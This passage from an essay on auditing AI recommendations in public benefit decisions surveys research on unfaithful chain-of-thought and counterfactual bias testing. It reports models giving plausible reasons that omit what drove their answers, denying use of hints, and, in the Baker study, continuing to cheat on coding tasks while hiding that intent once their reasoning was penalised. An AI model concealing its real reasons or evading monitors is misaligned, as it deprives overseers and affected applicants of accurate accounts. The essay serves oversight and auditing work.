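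The proposal is to prompt the model to write out intermediate steps. An agency can include a worked example in the prompt, tell the model to think step by step, or have it break the problem into smaller ones and solve the easiest first. In early studies, such prompting made answers to simple arithmetic and logic problems more accurate. Later studies found that models could favour an early guess, or reason correctly for several steps and then change course at the end. Written steps could also make false statements harder to detect by making the model seem more confident. Ping concludes that the method is too immature to solve the problem now, but may allow government AI to meet existing legal standards as it advances. An agency considering a tool could first check whether new prompting methods bring the tool's outputs up to those standards.

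That caution was sensible, although many models now write out their reasoning without a special prompt. Better reasoning helps with accuracy and makes the steps easier to follow, but it does not show that the written steps match the model's actual reasoning. Experiments have found chains of thought that leave out what drove the answer. Reproducing the result does not show a match either. An officer could follow the model's written steps from Dana's missing letter to a refusal, and agree with each one, even if the missing letter had no effect on the model.

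Ping bases the requirement of a match on *Chenery*, which does not quite support it. *Chenery* requires the agency to defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time. A chain of thought exists before the decision, so it meets that timing requirement whether or not it is faithful. The requirement that a reason be genuine comes from the census case, which the court meant to apply rarely. *Chenery* also concerns the agency's own grounds, and a model's text becomes one of them only when an official with the power to decide adopts it.

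Chains of thought are still worth keeping. If the model writes that Dana's poor spelling suggests dishonesty, the auditor has found a probable error that the refusal letter would not have shown. A chain of thought that shows no such error is much weaker evidence that none occurred. Agencies may also resist disclosing chains of thought. American courts usually let agencies keep internal deliberations out of the record, and an agency could try to describe a model's reasoning as internal deliberation.

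### An honest official with an unfaithful reason

Suppose the model recommends refusing Dana because of her spelling, but writes that she has not proved that she lost her job. An officer reads this, believes it and sends it to her as the council's reason. The officer has not lied, but whether the reason is a pretext depends on what the officer did before signing.

If the officer read the whole file and would have refused for lack of proof anyway, the stated reason is genuine, because it is the officer's own and the officer made the decision. The model's basis for recommending refusal then matters little, just as a colleague's grudge would matter little if the colleague had pointed out a real gap in the evidence. But the officer might not have noticed the gap, or thought it serious, without the recommendation. The council can investigate this by having other officers decide a sample of the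 same files without seeing the model's output. If they pay most of the applicants whom the first group refused, the recommendations probably influenced the decisions more than the refusal letters indicate.

If the officer approved the refusal without considering the file, the real reason was the model's recommendation, and the letter to Dana gives a reason that nobody acted on. This meets the plain definition of pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one, even though nobody meant to deceive her. An American court might hesitate to use the word, because the officials in the census case had deliberately searched for a justification. But Roberts also described the fault as a mismatch between the agency's explanation and how it actually decided, and that description fits an honest officer who signs without thinking.

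The council's knowledge may matter more than the officer's. If the council's tests show that the model's stated reasons often omit factors that changed the result, and the council keeps copying those reasons into letters, it can no longer claim to be honestly mistaken. The judge in the humanities-grant case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own once officials had adopted them, and a court could treat a model's stated reasons the same way if the council adopts them.

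In England, Dana would not need to prove pretext. Without showing bad faith, she could argue that the decision rested on her spelling, which is a prohibited consideration, or that the officer had let the model decide. She would still have to discover that her spelling had affected the decision, and she could not learn this from the letter.

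## Whether AI's stated reasons match what drives its decisions

Researchers can check a model's stated reasons by changing part of its input and, if the answer changes, seeing whether the model's explanation mentions that part. In such experiments, language models have often left out factors that changed their answers. How often they do so varies widely by model and task.

### Faithful, plausible and legally correct

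A stated reason is faithful if it matches what drove the output. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set several conditions for this. The answer must depend on each written step, so that replacing a step with its opposite would affect the answer. The steps must not leave out anything critical, but they need not describe every computation. Barez and colleagues also want the reasoning to be sound, but accept that a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning.

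Plausibility depends only on whether readers find the reason convincing. Researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised pattern for numbers of roughly that size. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as children learn at school. That method gives the right answer and the explanation was plausible, but it was not faithful to how the model had calculated the sum.

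Whether a reason is lawful is a separate question from whether it is plausible or faithful. If a model recommends refusing Dana because of her spelling, and that is the stated reason, the reason is faithful but unlawful. If the stated reason is instead her missing letter, it is plausible and perhaps lawful, but unfaithful. If an official gave that reason while knowing the real one, it would be pretext. An auditor who only compared the stated reasons with the Act would reject the first and accept the second, even though her spelling drove both recommendations.

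### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. On new questions, the models often chose that position even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added hints to exam questions, such as a professor's suggested answer or a leaked answer key. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does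 not indicate that an explanation is complete.

Young then tried the same kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A council's choice of model could therefore greatly affect this rate. The measurements are rough, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

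Which text the auditor reads also matters. Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which these models had followed a misleading hint and searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint (*Why Models Know But Don't Say*). In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. Some matches may be accidental, because the search words included ordinary ones such as "source" and "pattern". Even so, a council that saves only the final answer is probably discarding most of the evidence about what influenced that answer.

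Asking the model is not a reliable check either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they could see no hint in a question while using the hint to answer it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) criticize hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that these tests can overstate the problem. A chain of thought is much shorter than the computation behind it, so it has to omit things, and the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer. Not every omission should therefore be called deceptive. This is less reassuring when the omitted factor is a prohibited one, because that is the factor the auditor most needs to know about.

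### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

Official letters usually name the law behind a decision, and readers assume that this law determined the result. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested that assumption on seven downloadable models. In most tasks, they gave a model the facts of a case and asked whether a particular legal authority applied. The model had to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on, and give a verdict. The researchers then replaced the authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts the same, and asked again.

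In their illustration, prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without consent. The model is asked first whether this breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it breached Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applied each article should answer yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3.

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs, but their verdicts changed much less consistently. Each range below runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

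| Task | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed, main sample | Verdict changed, cases where it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a state breached human rights | Article 8 for Article 3 | 31.0% to 58.6% | 21.4% to 53.3% |
| Identifying the subject of a US Supreme Court opinion | Criminal procedure for economic activity | 30.0% to 76.7% | 33.3% to 66.7% |
| Finding an obligation in a confidentiality agreement | One obligation for another | 43.3% to 50.0% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
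| Choosing the holding of a US court decision | The name of a cited case for "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 21.7% | Not tested |

An unchanged verdict can be correct. If the prison staff did nothing wrong, the right answer is no under both articles. In the holdings task, the researchers changed only the cited case's name, and the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the right answer. A careful lawyer might also have ignored the name, so the 0% in the table is weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

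To deal with this problem, Sadhu and colleagues used a sample restricted to cases where the correct answer differed between the two authorities. A model that applied the named law correctly would change its verdict in every one. On the human rights and Supreme Court tasks, the rate rose for three of the five models tested and fell for the other two. On the confidentiality agreements, it rose for all six models, but each had at most 12 usable cases.

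Even in the restricted sample, a model can fail to change its verdict because it misapplied the law rather than ignored it. A model that considers each authority separately and is right 80% of the time would change its verdict 68% of the time: 64% when it is right both times and 4% when it is wrong both times. The models were right about the confidentiality agreements 58% to 77% of the time, so ordinary mistakes could explain most of the unchanged verdicts there. On the other two restricted samples, most models changed their verdicts much less often than their accuracy would predict, which is better evidence that the named law had a limited effect.

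Some of the changes were also noise. When the researchers reworded a human rights question without altering its meaning, 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts changed.

With 30 cases per test, one case changes the result by more than three percentage points. The 31.0% in the table has a margin of error from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance, so the study cannot rank them. There is stronger evidence for the broader finding that the models named the right authority almost every time on most tasks but relied on it inconsistently. Neither the largest model nor one built for legal reasoning closed this gap, although all seven are much smaller than today's strongest models.

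The researchers also tried to find where in the reasoning each verdict settled, by reading the model's internal state after every sentence. On the human rights task, the models named the authority again at or after that point in only 20% to 70% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, since a model could keep using a rule without repeating its name.

If the council's model cites section 2(c) when it recommends refusing Dana, the auditor knows that the model can find the right section, but not whether the recommendation depended on it.

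### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested factors that discrimination law prohibits. They asked language models to screen real résumés from IT workers, changing the names to suggest that a candidate was Black or white, male or female. Every prompt warned the model against bias. The warnings kept interview rates nearly equal when the prompt was simple, but gaps of up to 12% appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture. Telling a model to accept only the top 10% of candidates could have a similar effect. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones, and women over men.

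In one such setting, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning and chose Black and female candidates for interview 10% to 11% more often. For 63 résumés, the decision flipped when the name changed, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Some of those decisions might have flipped by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap. Race or gender therefore probably tipped some decisions that the model justified on other grounds.

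Removing the names would not fully solve the problem. In a further test on anonymised résumés, some models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni network at a historically Black college. The researchers reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by adjusting the models' internal representations of race and gender, but a council that rents its model from a vendor usually cannot do that.

The experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier, and it was simpler than real hiring because its prompts generally had no detailed job description. It is still the closest of these studies to Dana's case. Karvonen and Marks suggest that chains of thought may be less faithful in tasks like screening résumés, where a model can easily produce a respectable justification for either result. A model can do this just as easily for many decisions about hardship payments.

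### What training does to written reasoning

Developers often reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, which doesn't directly encourage it to write down everything that influenced that answer. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for using hints during training. According to Young, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Penalising a model's bad reasoning can make its written record less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The researchers advised developers not to put such pressure on written reasoning.

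A well-meaning vendor could cause the same problem by penalising any chain of thought that mentions an applicant's ethnicity. This would remove the mentions, but ethnicity might still affect the recommendations. An auditor should therefore ask whether the vendor scored the written reasoning during training. If it did, the absence of improper reasons from the record is weaker evidence that none affected the decisions.

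### The strongest models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small. Recent evidence on stronger models mainly concerns how much they can do without writing down their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

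*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on the institute's work, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

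OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without written steps. Later training by reward can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional.

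This evidence shows that the strongest models can do more reasoning than older ones without writing it down, but not that they misstate their reasons more often. A recommendation on Dana's file probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute maths problem. Some developers may have to report on this issue. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, these developers report to the EU's AI Office on how well people can monitor a model. A council could ask its vendor for the same information.

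### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete, especially if the model could not have done the task without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much models depend on their written reasoning. They took a correct chain of thought, put an error into one step, deleted the steps after it, and made the model continue. If the final answer was wrong, the model had probably relied on the altered step.

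For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. On the school problems, the model usually reached the right answer as if the error were not there. The kinds of error differed between tasks, but the pattern held when the researchers compared errors of the same kind. Numerical errors led to wrong answers about 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in the school problems.

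The experiment measures whether the answer depends on the text, which is only part of faithfulness. A model might rely on every step it wrote and also on something it left out. But according to Young, Baker and colleagues also argued that written reasoning can be highly informative to a monitor looking for misbehaviour, even if it does not exactly match the model's internal computation.

A small model may be unable to calculate someone's benefit over 26 fortnights of changing income without writing out the sums. An auditor who reads them could spot an assumption that income was steady, which was the flaw in Robodebt. The model doesn't need to write out steps to decide whether Dana's explanation sounds convincing. Whether a task requires written steps also depends on the model, so an auditor should expect fewer such tasks as models improve.

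### What an auditor may infer

A prohibited reason in the chain of thought probably indicates an error, but the auditor has to read it in context. For example, the chain of thought may include Dana's earlier refusal only as something to disregard.

An official can check a proper reason against the file. But the reason does not prove what drove the recommendation, because a model can write it whether or not it had any effect.

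Missing reasons are harder to interpret. If the chain of thought doesn't include the asthma of Dana's son, the model may have overlooked it or taken it into account without writing it down. The auditor may not need to know which, because the official has to consider the child's needs either way.

If the chain of thought doesn't mention a prohibited factor, how strongly this suggests the factor had no effect depends on how often the model would have mentioned it had it mattered. Suppose an auditor puts the chance that spelling affected Dana's recommendation at 10%, then reads the chain of thought and finds no mention of spelling. If the model mentions such influences 25% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. If it mentions them 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.1%. If it never mentions them, as with race and gender in the résumé experiment, the chance stays at 10%.

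The auditor would need to measure that rate on the council's own model, prompt and type of case, because the rates in these studies vary too much to apply elsewhere. The rate may also vary with the kind of factor. Young cites research in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%, so a high rate for one factor does not reliably predict the rate for another. Where the rate is low or unknown, the auditor has to test directly whether the factor changes the recommendation.

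## Testing influence by changing one fact

A claimant who proves that an official relied on a prohibited consideration can still lose, because the official might have made the same decision without it. The judge has to imagine what the official would have decided, which involves some guesswork. If a language model made the recommendation, an auditor can remove the prohibited fact and run the model again.

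### Whether the error mattered

The leading Australian ruling on materiality is the High Court's *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024). A Vietnamese man lost his visa after several prison sentences, and a tribunal refused to restore it. The tribunal had misapplied a ministerial direction on the factors it had to weigh. A lower court thought the error immaterial, but all seven High Court judges held that the decision "could realistically have been different" without it. The tribunal's written reasons showed that the error had contributed to the result. The judges declined to speculate about how the tribunal would otherwise have weighed the factors.

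The claimant has to prove materiality, but the threshold is low. *Clearing the air*, a note on the case by the law firm Clayton Utz, stresses that the word is "could", not "would", and that "realistically" excludes only fanciful or improbable possibilities. AUSPUBLAW's *What If?* describes the exercise as a counterfactual in which the court considers what would have happened without the error.

English law makes it harder for claimants to get a remedy. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015, requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the conduct complained of. A judge may disregard this rule only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

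UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes how the rule worked against a Ms Hippolyte, who wanted permission to stay in Britain indefinitely but did not meet the criteria. The trial judge agreed that the Home Secretary had fettered her discretion by never considering an exception, but he refused a remedy because he thought it highly likely that the decision would have been the same. The Court of Appeal reversed that refusal in 2025. According to Jackson's *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, this was the first time an appeal court had overturned such a refusal.

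Australian and English courts could reach different results on the same evidence. Suppose a model recommends refusing an applicant in all 30 runs when her file contains a prohibited fact, and in 24 of 30 runs when it doesn't. An Australian court would probably find the error material, since a one-in-five chance of payment is realistic. An English judge might well decide that refusal was highly likely anyway. Neither "realistic" nor "highly likely" is defined as a percentage, so a court can consider the measured rate but still has to judge whether the standard is met.

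Rerunning a model suits some legal errors better than others. The auditor can delete a fact that the council wrongly relied on, or add one that it overlooked. But in Hippolyte's case, the Home Secretary had failed to consider making an exception. Deleting a sentence from the file could not correct that error, and only a fresh decision could show what would have happened if she had considered one.

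### How to run the test

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that many failures of language models are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing responses to related inputs. A refusal may read perfectly well until somebody sets it beside the model's answer to an almost identical file. An auditor can make that comparison in five steps:

1. Choose a factor from the legal table, and write down in advance what change in outcome would suggest an error.
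2. Take a set of real files and make a second version of each that differs only in that factor.
3. Run both versions several times, using the same model, prompt and settings as the council.
4. Make a third version with a harmless change of about the same length, and run it equally often.
5. Compare the effect of the factor with the effect of the harmless change.

The test gives a warning sign if changing a prohibited factor changes the outcome, or if changing a mandatory factor leaves the outcome the same when the law suggests it should differ. Neither result proves much about an optional factor unless the council has published a policy on how to treat it.

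Auditors are most likely to skip the fourth step, which can reverse the conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions about patients to the model DeepSeek-R1. The answer changed 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. The model was sensitive to wording in general, and the experiment gave no good reason to think it was especially sensitive to gender. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of bias.

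They also re-examined a published claim that gender and writing style affected models' advice on treatment. After they allowed for the effect of rewording, only five of 120 statistical tests were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The stricter method still detected a small but clear effect of gender when models had to identify people's occupations from short biographies.

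*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) has this gap despite an otherwise careful design. The researchers tested models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care. They told each model to ignore matters such as race, insurance and housing, then added one phrase about the patient and recorded whether the rating changed. They also switched off random word choice so that repeated runs would not differ by chance. This shows that the added phrase changed the rating, but not that its meaning did, because the comparison file had no extra text and a neutral phrase in the same place might have had a similar effect.

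Repeating a run can therefore understate the ordinary variation. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), another triage audit, found that Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating only 0.4% of the time when given the same file twice. That rate is a useful minimum for ordinary variation, but changing a patient's gender also changes the text, so edits that shouldn't affect the rating are a fairer comparison than exact repeats.

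The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Young and Matthews tested five models on 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions based on real hospital records. The descriptions in each pair differed in the patient's gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, the most of any model, but the changes nearly balanced out, with men slightly more likely to get the less urgent rating. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two patients differently, it gave the less urgent rating to the woman about twice as often as to the man. An auditor who only counted changed ratings would have ranked Nemotron worst, but DeepSeek was the one that systematically disadvantaged women. Nemotron's instability is still a problem, though it bears more on rationality than on discrimination.

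### Two hundred hardship files

Section 3 of the invented Hardship Payments Act prohibits the council from considering an earlier application. To test whether the council's model complies, an auditor takes 200 files from people who have never applied before and adds a sentence to each: "The council refused this resident's application for a payment last March." The auditor also makes a version of each file with a harmless sentence instead: "The council updated this resident's address on its records last March." The auditor runs the model five times on each original and each altered version, 3,000 runs in total, and records the majority recommendation for each version.

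| Added sentence | Changed to refusal | Changed to approval | Total changed | Net shift towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier refusal | 18 files | 4 files | 11% | 7 percentage points |
| Address update | 10 files | 10 files | 10% | 0 |

The directions of the changes are strong evidence that the sentence about the earlier refusal pushed the model towards refusal. An auditor who compared only the totals could miss this effect, because they are almost the same. If the sentence had no systematic effect, each of the 22 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4, in either direction, would then be about 0.004, which is the two-sided p-value.

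That calculation leaves out the address sentence. Comparing the two net shifts directly gives a p-value of about 0.03, if the changes in the two tests are independent. The evidence is weaker because the effect of the address sentence is itself an estimate from only 200 files. The auditor should also report how many factors they tested, because testing 20 harmless factors and accepting any p-value below 0.05 produces about one false alarm on average.

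A mandatory factor, by contrast, should affect the recommendations. Section 2(a) requires the council to consider savings, so the auditor takes borderline files and raises each applicant's savings from £140 to £14,000. The files need to be borderline because the model might refuse a hopeless claim whatever the savings. Refusals should increase, because a household with £14,000 can probably pay its essential costs for a while. If the recommendations barely change, the model may not be receiving the figure or may be ignoring it.

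If changing a mandatory factor doesn't change the model's output, that is only a warning, because under *Tesco* the council decides how much weight to give the factor, and the official who reads the file may consider something the model ignored. The council would struggle to defend its model as rational if the output stayed the same when savings rose from £140 to £14,000, but the same result would be unremarkable if they rose only to £180. The auditor should therefore choose a change large enough that most officers would respond to it, and could check this by giving a few of the altered files to officers.

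### What the result proves for one applicant

The 200 files show that the model tends to treat earlier refusals as a reason to refuse again, but they don't show that it did so in Dana's case. Suppose the model refuses 60 of the original files and 74 after the auditor adds the sentence. The net increase of 14 is about 19% of the 74 refusals, so most of those people would probably have been refused without the sentence.

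*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) shows a similar gap between finding an effect and identifying the people it harmed. On a standard dataset with three protected attributes, changing those attributes altered 8.0% of a system's decisions, but only 0.90% were cases in which the person would have advanced but for the attributes. According to the study, a near miss is also not enough to infer bias, because an applicant may fall just below the pass mark because of a protected attribute or for good reasons.

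Dana needs a test of her own file, which contains an earlier refusal. Suppose the auditor runs the file through the model 30 times with that fact and 30 times without it. The model recommends refusal 12 times with the fact and 3 times without it. If the fact made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 1.5% of the time.

Without the fact, only three runs in 30 end in refusal, so at most three of the 12 refusals would have happened anyway. At least nine of the 12, or 75%, depended on the fact. That estimate is rough. With so few runs, the plausible range is about 20% to 92%. Ten times as many runs with the same proportions would narrow it to between 64% and 83%. Extra runs cost little, so there is little reason to stop at 30 when the decision affects whether someone can pay their rent.

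If the estimate holds up, Dana has a good case on materiality in both countries. Without the earlier refusal in her file, the model recommends payment in nine runs out of ten, so the outcome could realistically have been different, and an English judge could hardly find it highly likely that the model would have recommended refusal anyway. Chance also played a part, since the model usually recommended payment even with the earlier refusal in her file. But the council can't use chance as a defence, because that prohibited fact made a recommendation to refuse four times as likely.

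These figures describe the model, but the law is concerned with the council's decision. An officer may have refused Dana for reasons unrelated to the model's recommendation, or may have been directly influenced by the earlier refusal. Having other officers decide her file with and without the recommendation would help distinguish these possibilities, though it would produce far fewer decisions than rerunning the model.

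There is also some doubt about which alternative a court should imagine. It could imagine the council running the same model on a properly edited file, which fits a complaint that the model relied on a prohibited fact. Or it could imagine an officer deciding without a model, which fits a complaint that the council should never have left the decision to one. An auditor should state which alternative the test represents, because a result for one does not show what would have happened under the other.

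### Searching for causes that nobody listed

The procedure so far starts with a factor that a lawyer has put in a table. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE that starts with odd behaviour and looks for the cause. It has four stages:

- Sample: the system runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
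- Screen: a second model reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour, and fixes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a response.
- Investigate: the second model edits the prompt in five to 15 different ways. After each edit it collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
- Verify: a further check scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one investigation, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain computer code that included a function for picking random numbers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which was misleading because it could return numbers above "max". Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested, even though it worked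 through the arithmetic correctly.

The other edits ruled out rival explanations. Gemma still made the mistake about 93% of the time when the function appeared without the surrounding program, so that program was not the cause. A comment explaining what the inputs really did reduced the error only to 73%. A council could investigate a strange refusal in the same way. If someone suspected Dana's spelling, the length of her letter or the order of her documents, the system could test each in turn.

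CHIVE counts an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, counts it as having no effect if the change is 15 points or less, and discards anything in between. These thresholds keep noise out of a research dataset, but they are too coarse for a legal audit. In Dana's file, refusals fell from 12 to 3, a drop of 30 points, so CHIVE would have discarded the result. An auditor would need more runs and a lower threshold, because a prohibited factor can matter in law without dominating the outcome.

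Each investigation cost about one to two dollars in fees for the second model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Even at several times that price, an investigation would cost far less than a judicial review, and a council could afford one for any refusal that an applicant disputes.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the results to test three tools that read a model's internal workings. They showed another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour, first without help and then with one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, which scored about 0.81 with or without them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Two other predicting models did no better with the tools, and one did worse.

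This bears on a question left open by the experiment with planted goals, in which some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools. A planted goal often shows up inside the model as an idea that nothing in the prompt mentions. Ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, so finding that idea inside the model is no surprise. One tool described both the fact and the behaviour in most cases, but its descriptions included the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. An auditor using that tool on Dana's file might learn that the model had represented her earlier refusal, but not whether it affected the decision.

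Such tools may still be useful. The researchers barred them from altering the model's internal state, and doing so is one of the better ways to find causes. Better tools may also come. For now, however, an auditor who can rerun the model has little reason to prefer reading its internals. The tools would be most valuable where no clean edit exists, but the researchers see the tools' failure here as a bad sign for those harder cases.

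Asking the model whether a fact mattered is no substitute for this test either. When the researchers asked two untrained models whether removing a hint would change their answer, the smaller one almost always said yes and the larger one almost always said no, regardless of whether the answer actually changed. Training on CHIVE's results improved their predictions, but a different model trained on the same results did equally well, so the models did not seem to have special insight into themselves.

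### Precedent, sympathy and human judges

Researchers can also change one fact to compare AI with people. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 American federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the defendant's conviction and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, and each judge saw one of the four versions. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

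The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. An auditor who read only the reasons would have concluded that precedent and policy influenced the decisions and character did not, the opposite of what the experiment found. Each judge decided only one version of the case, so the experiment shows an effect across the group but cannot identify which judges were swayed.

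Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran the same experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The model followed precedent and was unaffected by sympathy. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) had found the same pattern in 91 students at elite American law schools. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, including one that explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but its responses still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant.

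GPT-4o followed the law of relevant considerations better than the judges did, since the defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal. Posner and Saran doubt that this makes it the better judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, they suggest that experienced judges depart from strict rules for good reason. That may be true of a judge who can see that a precedent would produce an injustice, but it is a weaker defence of treating two defendants differently because one is more likeable.

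The summary also describes GPT-4o's formalism as embedded in its architecture, but a handful of failed prompts cannot establish that. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that language models playing jurors did respond to a defendant's emotion and remorse, and to how well the defendant's background matched the juror's assigned ideology. The two studies used different models, roles and cases, so their results do not contradict each other. But given these results, an auditor cannot assume that if sympathy does not affect a model's decisions in one task, it will not affect them in another.

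*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), a later, larger experiment, also reported no effect of precedent on human judges, this time among 299 judges from seven countries. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a follow-up comparing AI models with human judges on which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner still doubted that AI models decide for the reasons they give.

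People also use fewer factors than they claim to. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a study of bail decisions in which a simple two-factor rule gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants. American courts list up to 13 factors to decide whether a trademark confuses consumers, but two seem to settle most cases. If an auditor finds that only two of a model's mandatory factors ever change its recommendations, the officers it replaced may have been no better. The council could not rely on that comparison in court, but it matters when choosing between the model and the officers.

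### When one edit changes several things

Few facts in a written file can be changed without also changing what else the file implies. The sentence about Dana's earlier refusal also implies that she was short of money last year, which might cast doubt on whether her loss of income was sudden. A new surname may suggest a different religion or age as well as a different ethnicity. Yang and colleagues argue that every such edit makes other changes besides the intended one, because a fact can be worded in many ways and each wording may affect the model differently.

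The auditor can reduce the problem by expressing the same fact in several ways. One version could mention the earlier refusal in Dana's letter, another tick a box on the form, and a third mention an earlier application without its result. If all three push the model towards refusal, the wording is unlikely to be the cause. CHIVE uses a separate check to flag edits that change more than one factor, which removed roughly a tenth of the cases that reached it.

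Proxies cause the opposite problem, because a clean edit can miss a real influence. If the auditor changes Dana's recorded ethnicity but not her postcode, the recommendation may stay the same even though the model penalises the postcode. Young and Matthews found something like this when they removed identifying details from patient files. DeepSeek's tendency to underrate women disappeared when they removed name, gender and age, but when they left age in, women were still 1.25 times as likely as men to get the less urgent rating.

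The auditor should therefore test each likely proxy separately, for example by changing only the postcode. Changing every fact that tends to go with ethnicity would be a mistake, because it would also change savings, which the council must consider.

### Facts that matter only together

Two facts can have an effect together that neither has alone. In the random-number example, Gemma regularly got the range wrong only when the code kept both "min" and "max". If either was replaced, it usually got the range right. Young and Matthews found a similar pattern in Gemini-3-Flash, which disadvantaged women when both the name and the stated gender changed, but showed no such tendency when only the stated gender did, so an auditor who changed only the stated gender would have missed the bias.

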